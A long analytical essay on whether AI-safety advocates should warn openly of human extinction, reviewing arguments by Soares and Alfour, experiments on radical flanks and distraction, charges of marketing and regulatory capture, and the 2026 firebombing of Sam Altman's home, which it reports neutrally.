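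Soares argues that people who hedge like this waste the meeting and look evasive. Listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed by a belief, and they treat it as embarrassing too. They may also sense that she is holding something back. In the discussion under *A case for courage*, he approves of telling someone that you think AI is their most likely cause of death. He disapproves when someone who mainly fears superintelligence says only that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons.

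He also objects when people who think the danger is substantial say that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because so much is at stake. That argument is close to the cost-benefit case for AI policy, and its arithmetic is sound. But a commenter pointed out that people hear such arguments all the time and have learned to ignore them, so the argument can justify a policy without persuading people to support it.

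Soares's evidence that bluntness works comes mostly from early readers of the book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is an impressive response to a book with such a title. However, most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would endorse it publicly, which limits how much their support helps a campaign that needs votes.

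Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the best objections in the discussion. He thinks it is obviously false that people in politics should always describe an issue as they see it, whatever their listeners care about. He also finds it annoying when people treat a contentious claim as obvious, because listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. He thinks Washington has become more receptive almost entirely because AI has improved, not because advocates have become braver. Soares replied that congressional staff were already receptive in summer 2023, and that blunt advocates were responsible for much of the progress since then. Neither has evidence that could separate the effect of better AI from the effect of blunter advocacy.

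Honesty might be a duty even if it doesn't persuade anyone. A lobbyist who worries about both bioweapons and superintelligence can still spend a meeting on bioweapons without deceiving anyone, but she becomes misleading if she lets a senator think that bioweapons are her main concern when they are not. To tell the difference, Soares suggests asking whether she would still put bioweapons first if the whole world already considered the race to superintelligence suicidal. He bets that most people in her position would not.

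Honest people will also say different things. One commenter, who took the view that the risk is about 25%, said they could not honestly announce that the race "is ridiculous and should stop", because a movement to stop it might make many possible futures worse. The commenter compared such an announcement to Iranian leftists' confident demands for an end to the Shah's regime, made without knowing what would replace it. Another commenter replied that many people with this view would like AI development to stop if someone could arrange it well, but they tell outsiders only that stopping is naive and omit that preference, which would surprise a legislator most.

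### Reasons that match the demand

Campaigners who warn of extinction but ask only for reporting rules give people a reason to doubt the warning. Soares makes this point about California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 bill on very large AI models that the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. He describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* notes that the bill did a little more, because it also clarified how the legal standard of reasonable care applies to advanced models. But it was still mild compared with the danger that worried some of its drafters.

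Soares had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose strong, enforceable rules. He later noticed that Senator Ted Cruz was attacking AI regulation as helpful to China, and that J.D. Vance was attacking it as helpful to established companies. Soares concluded that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate a normal young industry. He asks why its supporters would want annual reports if they really thought everyone might die.

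The same logic applies to people who want to halt AI development. A halt would mean giving up so much that preventing deepfakes or saving artists' commissions could hardly justify it, while even a modest risk of extinction might. If a campaigner demands a halt but cites deepfakes, a legislator can sensibly offer her a law on deepfakes instead. An older forum post, *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, made a related argument about artists protesting against AI-generated images. It predicted that the artists would seek rules that suited people worried about extinction only "by coincidence". Limits on training data, for instance, might keep useful data from researchers trying to make AI safe, and bad rules could be hard to repeal.

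An organiser at PauseAI once thought that people who joined for any reason would come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to care about animals. In the discussion of Soares's essay, the organiser described giving up this view after about a year. The managers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, had shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright had also attracted little attention. The organiser now wants the threat of extinction "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI does. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken its safety commitments, the signs, speeches and a comic sketch all mentioned extinction.

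PauseAI's experience is useful because hardly anyone else has tried to convert recruits in this way and reported what happened. But the campaigns failed at the recruiting stage, so they don't show whether recruits would have changed their minds later. PauseAI also didn't send the same artists a message about extinction, which might have failed too. And copyright matters to far fewer people than jobs or children do.

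Shlegeris doubts that a tougher SB 1047 would have done better. He thinks it would have been easier to attack, and he can't see who would have switched sides to support it, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the bill certainly wouldn't have. Soares mainly argued that a blunter bill would have improved the public conversation and mattered more if it had passed. He had no strong view about whether it would have been more likely to become law, and he recalled telling the drafters that it would be less likely to pass, though he admitted that this memory might be hindsight.

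One of the drafters thought a slightly weaker bill might have become law, and California's adoption of the milder SB 53 a year later supports that view. Giving a reason that matches the remedy may therefore help campaigners get a law worth having, but California's experience doesn't suggest that it makes a law easier to pass. A demand for a halt doesn't always need to mention extinction either, since the text of the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence left it out.

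### Ten years of avoiding the subject

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour accuses people who fear extinction of having spent a decade finding respectable ways not to talk about it. Alfour designed the lobbying programme of ControlAI, which briefs legislators on superintelligence. He divides political work into four steps: getting someone's attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them act. He says most policy groups behave as if persuasion were the difficult part, so they worry about respectability and the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in politics without seeming extreme. Alfour thinks persuasion is the easiest step, because people already want to stay alive. In his experience, most legislators have never heard the argument.

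Alfour calls the resulting pattern the "spectre". An engineer who fears extinction joins the safety team at an AI company, a policy graduate joins a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to politicians, and a philanthropist funds them both. Each person can defend their choice, but together such choices left the public uninformed while companies began racing to build superintelligence. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or binding regulation. Alfour thinks the group's campaign proved them wrong, because 112 British lawmakers backed it in little more than a year.

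The history supports about half of this charge. The movement mostly neglected voters, but it was not silent about existential risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the turn towards social media as a change of strategy, after a decade in which wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on influencing elite institutions. Those donors were paying for people to urge the institutions to take existential risk seriously. The 2023 extinction statement, which Alfour shows to legislators more often than any other document, also came from the community he is criticising.

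In the comments on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, one critic argued that Alfour needed to show that his direct approach worked better than the work he was disparaging, and that signatures on a statement couldn't show this. The critic had found a speech in which a member of Parliament warned about superintelligence. Much of the speech was about experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for worrying behaviour, so the direct approach had apparently relied on evidence from the sort of technical work that Alfour calls avoidance. Another commenter doubted that informing people is enough, arguing that a politician may sign a vague statement as soon as she hears about a danger but will need much more convincing before she votes to stop companies from making a lot of money.

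Alfour answered that his essay wasn't a report on ControlAI's effectiveness. He was writing mainly for people who value honesty in itself and think it wrong to work on AI policy while hiding a belief that AI could cause extinction. This answer bases his case on the duty of honesty again, which is a stronger argument than the claim that openness works. For that claim, he reports a success but has nothing to compare it with.

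Before ControlAI concentrated on superintelligence, it ran a campaign against deepfakes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Alfour posted his essay, called that campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour rejected the accusation. But Soares expects this kind of suspicion when people campaign about something else and are known to fear extinction, and a hostile company could voice it too.

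### Making moderates look reasonable

Blunt campaigners might also help people who never use blunt language. A person who wants mandatory testing can look moderate beside someone who wants to shut down AI research. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its *radical flank*. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Radical Flank* that a group can be radical in its tactics, in its political demands, or in its beliefs, language and unwillingness to compromise.

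Doom rhetoric uses radical language and often comes with radical demands, but radical tactics are rarer in AI campaigning. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, police arrested three members of Stop AI after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI says that Stop AI's founders started their own group because PauseAI would not let them break the law. Some moderates keep their distance even from PauseAI. Fournes, writing for PauseAI, says that people like Yoshua Bengio do so deliberately, to protect a middle-ground position.

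People who see a radical group might judge a moderate one more kindly by contrast, or they might decide that the whole movement is mad. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Everyone read about a moderate campaign group, which was always described the same way, and a second group whose tactics and agenda were each either moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics included damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars. The radical agenda was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, while the moderate one was to phase them out of cars and buildings over 15 years.

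| The other group's tactics and agenda | Support for the moderate animal rights group | Support for the moderate climate group |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.8 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in both, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations on average. A radical agenda had no reliable effect on that support. Lawful campaigners who demand a halt to AI belong in the third row. Support for the moderate groups was only slightly higher there than in the first row, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

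The radical group lost a lot of support in both experiments. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda cut support for the group from 4.46 to 2.53, a bigger loss than radical tactics caused. Simpson and colleagues also acknowledge that their design may favour a contrast effect, because people read about the two groups in quick succession. Outside an experiment, opponents can try to convince the public that the groups are the same. Although PauseAI unequivocally condemned an attack in spring 2026, Transformer noted that the man involved had reportedly posted 34 messages on the group's public Discord server.

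Polling around real protests has found a similar benefit. The activist group Just Stop Oil staged a wave of disruptive protests in Britain in 2022. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) summarises research by Ostarek and colleagues, which found that support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% just before the protests to 53.7% just after. The fund finances climate activism, so it has a reason to favour this result. A before-and-after poll also can't rule out that something else changed opinion.

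Other experiments are less encouraging. In two by Dasch and colleagues, a violent flank raised support for nonviolent campaigners in Britain, but in the United States the nonviolent group gained nothing and the violent one lost support. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* is a much larger test, with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens and predictions registered in advance. Reading about extreme protests made people less supportive of the group responsible, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme protests did more damage, and a more moderate climate group gained nothing from them.

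Researchers don't agree on how far such harm spreads. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics lowered people's opinion of the activists but not of the wider climate movement. But Dasch and colleagues cite studies of actual events, which found that Green parties received fewer votes where environmental sabotage had happened nearby and that violent protests against racism led more white Americans to vote Republican.

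The French experiment deserves more weight than the smaller ones, so moderates shouldn't count on a radical group to help them. Nearly all of this research, though, concerns blockades, vandalism and violence. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* also counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, and its three experiments found that extreme tactics reduced support for the cause. But that result doesn't show the effect of rhetoric alone. None of these studies compared a group that predicts extinction with one that makes the same demand in milder language, which is the experiment that campaigners like Soares would need.

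### Candour and alarm

Advocates of stating extinction risk openly often seem to defend two things at once: saying plainly what they believe and how sure they are, and setting out to frighten people. Most of their arguments support only the first.

Soares judges speakers by whether they have plainly named the main problem, not by whether they have caused as much concern as they can. In his sample wording for a conversation with a senator, the speaker politely says that the senator needn't agree, offers to explain her reasons and suggests working together where their interests overlap. Soares also accepts that sounding arrogant and overconfident can provoke a backlash. His argument about SB 1047 requires campaigners to give a large enough reason for what they want, which they can do calmly. Alfour wants legislators to hear about extinction, which they can do in a quiet briefing.

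Somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 5% would be lying if she told an audience that they were all going to die. She can say that there is a serious chance of extinction and give her number, but that alone isn't doom rhetoric. Soares, by contrast, believes that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so he is using doom rhetoric when he puts that belief first, however gently he speaks. He and the few who share his estimate can therefore defend doom rhetoric by appealing to the duty to be honest, but that duty gives the much larger group of worried moderates no reason to imitate them.

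The case for alarm has to rest on its effects. The writer Erik Hoel made that case openly in a 2023 post, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, when he told AI safety advocates to copy what had worked for climate activists, "basically panic, lobbying, and outrage". Advocates can also defend alarm with the theory of the radical flank, which holds that somebody has to look extreme for moderates to benefit, but the only experiments that varied the radicalism of a group's agenda found no reliable gain.

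A campaigner can reject Hoel's advice and still want everyone to hear about extinction. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a forum post from early 2025, urges advocates to stop arguing with insiders and inform the general public, who mostly think that AI means chatbots. But it criticises "shrill, jargon-heavy" accounts that call AI models "shoggoths", after a fictional monster, without explaining why. It also warns against protesting too early, because persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject and haven't heard the case before, so a bad first impression could be damaging. The post offers no evidence that small protests have done such damage, and several commenters disputed the warning.

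One such advocate, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, thought groups like PauseAI were useful because they inform people. But in the Observatory's research on how to tell the public about extinction risk, a leading AI professor speaking through a news outlet people already trusted seemed to work best.

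## Does alarm distract from present harms, cost trust or provoke a backlash?

Even an honest warning about extinction can do damage. Critics say such warnings draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing, and that campaigners will look foolish if years pass without a catastrophe. Some suspect that the warnings help AI companies sell their products, or speed up the AI race that campaigners want to stop. Since April 2026, some have also blamed doom rhetoric for an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Researchers have properly tested only the claim that warnings distract from present harms, and it looks mostly wrong for the general public.

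### Headlines about extinction

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to near-term harms. In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial's view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". At the time, nobody had systematically checked whether people who hear about extinction become less concerned about anything else.

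Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three experiments on 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each person saw either no headlines or five headlines with short opening texts. Each group's headlines portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society or praised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

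Participants then rated existential risks, near harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third study used all three questions.

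The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause near harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
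| Likelihood of near harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of near harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that stayed statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them had been false, three or four would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by luck.

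Five of the six results for near harms are positive or close to zero. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (*P* = 0.051). The third study had more people and found a slight rise. The *P*-value for that rise implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the second study's is unlikely.

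People in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing near-term harms than existential ones, and more likely to, whichever headlines they had seen. They rated the two kinds of harm as about equal in impact. Hoes had no obvious wish to help people who warn about extinction. She announced the results by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom", as the forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out.

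One explanation, given in that post's title, is that the two worries are complements, meaning that having one makes a person more likely to have the other. Someone who reads that AI companies can't control their most advanced systems may also trust those companies less with hiring software. In the first study, extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing near-term harms, which fits this idea. The experiment on electricity use found a similar effect in the other direction, with people who read about AI's energy use becoming gloomier about its effect on humanity.

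But participants read only five headlines and answered straight away. Most of the ratings also let them say they were very worried about every risk at once. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings. A newspaper editor would also naturally compare extinction headlines with other headlines rather than with none. If an extinction story replaces one about biased hiring software, readers learn less about that software, even if the extinction story doesn't change how they feel about it.

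### Hearings, grants and front pages

Alarm about AI could take up legislators' limited time even if voters still worry about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open how alarm affects political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

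*Big bang, low bar* notes that officials discussed extinction from AI in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. This shows that the subject took up officials' time, but the distraction hypothesis holds for governments only if that time came from work on present harms. A hearing on superintelligence might instead replace one on farm subsidies. The hearing might also leave a committee with staff who understand AI and can work on deepfakes next.

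Money for research on existential risk also doesn't necessarily come from work on present harms. A donor who gives $10 million to research on controlling superintelligence takes nothing from research on bias if she would otherwise have given it to malaria charities. But when a government agency has a fixed budget for AI research, funding one project can mean rejecting another. The forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI* argues that attention and resources probably haven't moved away from current harms. Researchers could test this by counting hearings, grants and news stories on existential risk and on current harms before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, and comparing the trend for current harms with the trend for other technology issues.

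For each supposed effect of talk about extinction, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) asks whether the effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone from current harms. One supposed effect is an increase in hype and investment. Investment in AI did rise, but the paper offers a simpler explanation. ChatGPT attracted the money, it suggests, and the resulting rush of development made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, a richer industry might make current harms more noticeable.

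In September 2026, just after Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk joined calls to slow AI development, Lennard (2026) aimed the accusation of distraction at the companies themselves. Her Intercept article, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls such talk a "highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

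Lennard's column makes a stronger case about the motive for extinction warnings than about their effect. The warnings may have been convenient for the executives without changing how anyone felt about a nearby data centre. Her examples suggest that the public kept paying attention to near-term harms through more than three years of such warnings. Evidence that legislators dropped a bill on data centres or surveillance to make time for superintelligence would support her claim, but she mentions none.

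### What happens if nobody dies

In 2023, some people who took extinction risk seriously thought the warnings might have succeeded too early. If AI capable of killing everyone was still 20 years away, by 2028 people would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms, and the scientists and politicians who had talked about extinction would look silly. Voters might then dismiss the warnings as they had failed predictions of environmental collapse, and be unwilling to listen when the danger did arrive.

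Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would conclude that there had been nothing to worry about. The counter-reply was that impressive AI isn't necessarily dangerous. If people benefited for years from systems that seemed harmless, opponents could say that doomers had slowed down something wonderful for no reason.

So far the evidence supports the optimists. AI has advanced fast since 2023, and people were still listening in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made extinction front-page news. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball finds it odd that Coxon's post had such an impact when Stephen Hawking, Nick Bostrom and many others had already given similar warnings. He suggests the post may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about how quickly AI was advancing. If he is right, the earlier warnings hadn't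 exhausted the public's patience, and visible progress had made the new one more believable.

Still, critics do use old warnings against new ones. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, describes a rogue model, frightened researchers and calls for a moratorium, then reveals that all of this happened in March 2023. This is effective because readers know the world didn't end. But the pause letter never said it would end by 2026, and the one-sentence extinction statement gave no date.

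Some of the newer warnings include dates that haven't passed yet, so they can still be tested. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. If humanity survives to 2036, how much should that count against these warnings?

It should count for very little against Hubinger and a lot against anyone who was nearly certain. Imagine a listener who starts out undecided, giving a 50% chance that the speaker is right about a risk of *p* over the next ten years and a 50% chance that there is no risk at all. After ten years in which nothing happens, her confidence in the speaker should be

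$$\frac{0.5 \times (1-p)}{0.5 \times (1-p) + 0.5} = \frac{1-p}{2-p}.$$

If the speaker said 10%, a quiet decade lowers the listener's confidence in the speaker from 50% to 47%. If the speaker said 95%, it falls to 5%. A campaigner who gives a modest number and admits she could be wrong therefore loses much less trust after a quiet decade than one who presents doom as nearly certain.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial defence. They say that everyone will die *if* somebody builds superintelligence, so ten years in which nobody builds it wouldn't refute them. But listeners may forget the condition, and few people update their opinions by formula. Most of those who heard about Hubinger's estimate probably remember that a man at Anthropic thought AI might kill everyone, and politicians who repeated it could lose votes as a result long before 2036.

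### Is it marketing?

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". Anthropic and OpenAI were each hoping to sell shares to the public at a valuation of around a trillion dollars, and to justify that price they needed investors to believe their technology was extraordinarily powerful. Warning that AI could kill everyone helps persuade them, he argues, because a technology that can wipe out civilisation can surely also do routine office work.

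Coxon anticipated the charge, writing in his post that this was "not a marketing stunt". He resigned just before the company was to sell shares, which would be an odd way to promote it. Geoffrey Hinton also left his job, at Google, so that he could speak more freely about AI's dangers. People were warning of them well before there was anything to sell. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a blog post from 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

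These replies deal with the accusation that the speakers are lying. Serazio's claim is harder to answer, because he says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. But that claim needs evidence, and some of his evidence counts against it. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. The ones he mentions show AI organising book clubs and helping with eulogies. Companies apparently try to make AI look friendly when they advertise it.

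Investors might react differently from customers, but Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. Share prices fall for many reasons, and a few days of trading can't settle the matter. Still, anyone who thinks extinction talk raises valuations has to explain why investors sold. They may have feared strict regulation more than they admired the technology, in which case they took the warnings seriously.

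Ball thinks AI companies have spent years cultivating a myth of exceptionally clever men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that journalists therefore treat anyone who works at such a company as an authority on the fate of humanity. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock. Ball wishes she had questioned where such numbers come from.

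He has a point about the interview. But an argument doesn't become wrong because employees of AI companies repeat it, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom were making this one before most of these companies existed. Campaigners can protect themselves by relying less on company insiders, who know a lot about the technology but also have shares in the companies or quarrels with former employers. The Existential Risk Observatory's finding about professors suggests they needn't lose much of their audience by doing so.

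### Is it a bid for favourable rules?

A second suspicion is that companies talk about extinction to achieve *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Suppose a licence to train advanced models costs $20 million a year in testing and staff. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion a year, but half for a start-up with $40 million. The bigger company might welcome the licence rule even if it did nothing for safety, and a frightened public would be more likely to accept the rule.

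This charge fits licensing best, and Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing partly because it would leave AI in few hands. Disclosure rules cost much less, and legislators can exempt small developers. A halt would hurt the leading companies most, because they have spent the most on building the next model. But a company could still gain from a halt if it was ahead when the halt began, which is a good reason to look closely at who proposes the terms.

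Much of the AI industry's lobbying also conflicts with the idea that the industry is using fear to get itself regulated. AI companies and investors fought SB 1047, and AI executives back Leading the Future. But companies want different things, and Anthropic in particular has favoured some rules while warning of catastrophe.

The best protection against capture is to examine the rule rather than its supporters' motives. A legislator can ask whether small firms could comply, whether independent experts would do the testing and whether the largest companies could fail it. If so, it doesn't matter much that some executive expects to profit. Suspicion about motives still makes campaigning harder. People who distrust AI companies are natural supporters of strict regulation, but they may reject a warning about extinction because they first heard it from Altman.

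### Does talk of doom feed the race?

Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, that campaigners' warnings have already made the danger worse. In this account, warning that superintelligence could destroy the world also means saying that it is possible and immensely powerful, and ambitious people who hear this decide to build it.

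His history of the leading companies is damaging:

- *DeepMind.* Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to the Singularity Institute, the organisation that later became MIRI, and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the same community, was another important early investor.
- *OpenAI.* Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, and co-founded OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, directed $30 million to the company.
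- *Anthropic.* Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to found a rival, and gave the safety community's ideas about alignment as a reason.

From 2015 to 2022, leaders of that community also invited AI companies to recruit at their conferences. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two of its leading figures in 2013, including MIRI's head at the time, whether an awareness campaign might inspire people to speed up the research. Both said that was entirely plausible, but neither seemed to him very interested in the question.

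Transformer's reporter, who is much more sympathetic to AI safety, agrees that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* was part of the motivation for OpenAI. So it is fair to say that fear of AI helped create companies that are now racing to build it. It is less clear how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result, because Google and Facebook already had big AI research groups and plenty of commercial reasons to expand them.

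Landau-Taylor expects the same thing from governments. If campaigners persuade the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, he thinks the government will take over the research for military purposes, as it has with every powerful new technology for a century. The same researchers would continue their work in military laboratories. He considers this more likely than a halt. His warning applies to campaigners who ask for a pause as well as those who ask for regulation.

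This prediction is weaker than the history. Landau-Taylor compares AI campaigners to the environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and ended up with coal-fired power stations. He means to show how campaigns backfire, but the comparison also shows that campaigners can get a government to hold back a powerful technology. People feared nuclear power because of accidents and radiation, whereas governments wanted nuclear weapons for an advantage over their enemies, and AI could be treated in either way.

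The effect of a warning therefore depends on which part of it officials take away. The claim that whoever builds powerful AI first will dominate the world gives them a reason to hurry, while the claim that nobody who builds it will be able to control it is a reason for everyone to stop, including the military. Doom rhetoric like Yudkowsky and Soares's makes the second claim, but the national-security arguments that campaigners use as a milder alternative often come close to the first. Amodei's picture of 50 million geniuses appearing in one country might frighten a head of state into regulating AI, or it might make him want the geniuses for his own country.

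Landau-Taylor sees no good reason to think superintelligence is coming soon, so for him the main harms of alarm are wasted effort and damage to useful technology. Someone who thinks the danger is near would consider the potential harm far greater. They would have to weigh the chance that another warning leads to a treaty against the chance that it leads to a bigger military programme, and the companies' history gives them reason to worry about the military programme.

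### Do calls for a ban crowd out smaller measures?

Some people who want moderate rules think campaigns for a ban get in their way. Gyges argues in *Against Doom & Pause AI* that AI is dangerous in roughly the way physics and biology are, perhaps more so, and that governments should manage it with similar methods. In Gyges's view, calls for a long or permanent ban add "noise" and make it harder to get better measures, such as safety evaluations, criteria for releasing models and research into how models work internally. Gyges also quotes Anton Leicht, who thinks campaigns for a pause will probably fail and will "leave behind a much worse environment of AI politics".

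Alarm could backfire in several ways. A campaign for a ban could use up legislators' limited patience for AI. Companies could treat every modest bill as the first step towards a ban, and label a reporting requirement "doomer" policy as readily as they would a treaty. Moderates might also have to spend time explaining that they disagree with the protesters.

The opposite could also happen, as radical flank theory suggests. A legislator who wants to do something but won't vote for a ban may welcome a testing bill, especially since likely voters prefer mandatory standards to a ban.

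Neither side has much evidence. Simpson and colleagues found that a radical agenda had no reliable effect on how people felt about campaign groups, but Gyges and Leicht are worried about what happens in legislatures over several years. Gyges's complaint also applies more to a campaign for a permanent ban, which might keep safety researchers and AI companies on opposite sides for decades, than to a six-month pause, which is over quickly if it does no good.

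### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. The authorities say that less than an hour later a 20-year-old man from Texas tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt.

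Prosecutors say that the man accused of attacking the OpenAI CEO's home with a Molotov cocktail was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that the document advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, listed names and addresses, and contained an admission of trying to kill the victim. The federal complaint also says that he wrote about "our impending extinction", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He faces federal and state charges, including two state counts of attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty.

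His lawyer, however, said in May that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures to address the danger of AI on humanity" and blamed a mental health crisis, Newsday (2026) reported. On 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the defence said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack but wasn't seeking diversion for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. The district attorney maintains that the incident was a "targeted attack".

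Both accounts could be true. If the document is his, he was thinking about extinction when he went to San Francisco. We still wouldn't know whether he would have become violent without hearing about it, because a person in a psychotic crisis may take up whatever frightening idea is available. That possibility doesn't clear doom rhetoric of blame, since any widely broadcast message will reach some people who are ill.

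Others quickly blamed doom rhetoric. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) suggested that "apocalyptic framing" had become dangerous in itself. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) quoted Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has followed anti-AI groups for years and who argued that rhetoric about imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious people "even without explicit calls for violence".

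In an earlier scare, in November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing when Goldman was writing in April 2026. Campaigners will find this case harder to dismiss than the attack on Altman's home, because it involved a group's co-founder rather than an occasional visitor to its chat server.

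Safety groups quickly condemned the April attack. The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day, in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. None of his messages on its Discord server explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. In another message, which Goldman quotes, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said that he had joined its online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after somebody firmly told him that it would.

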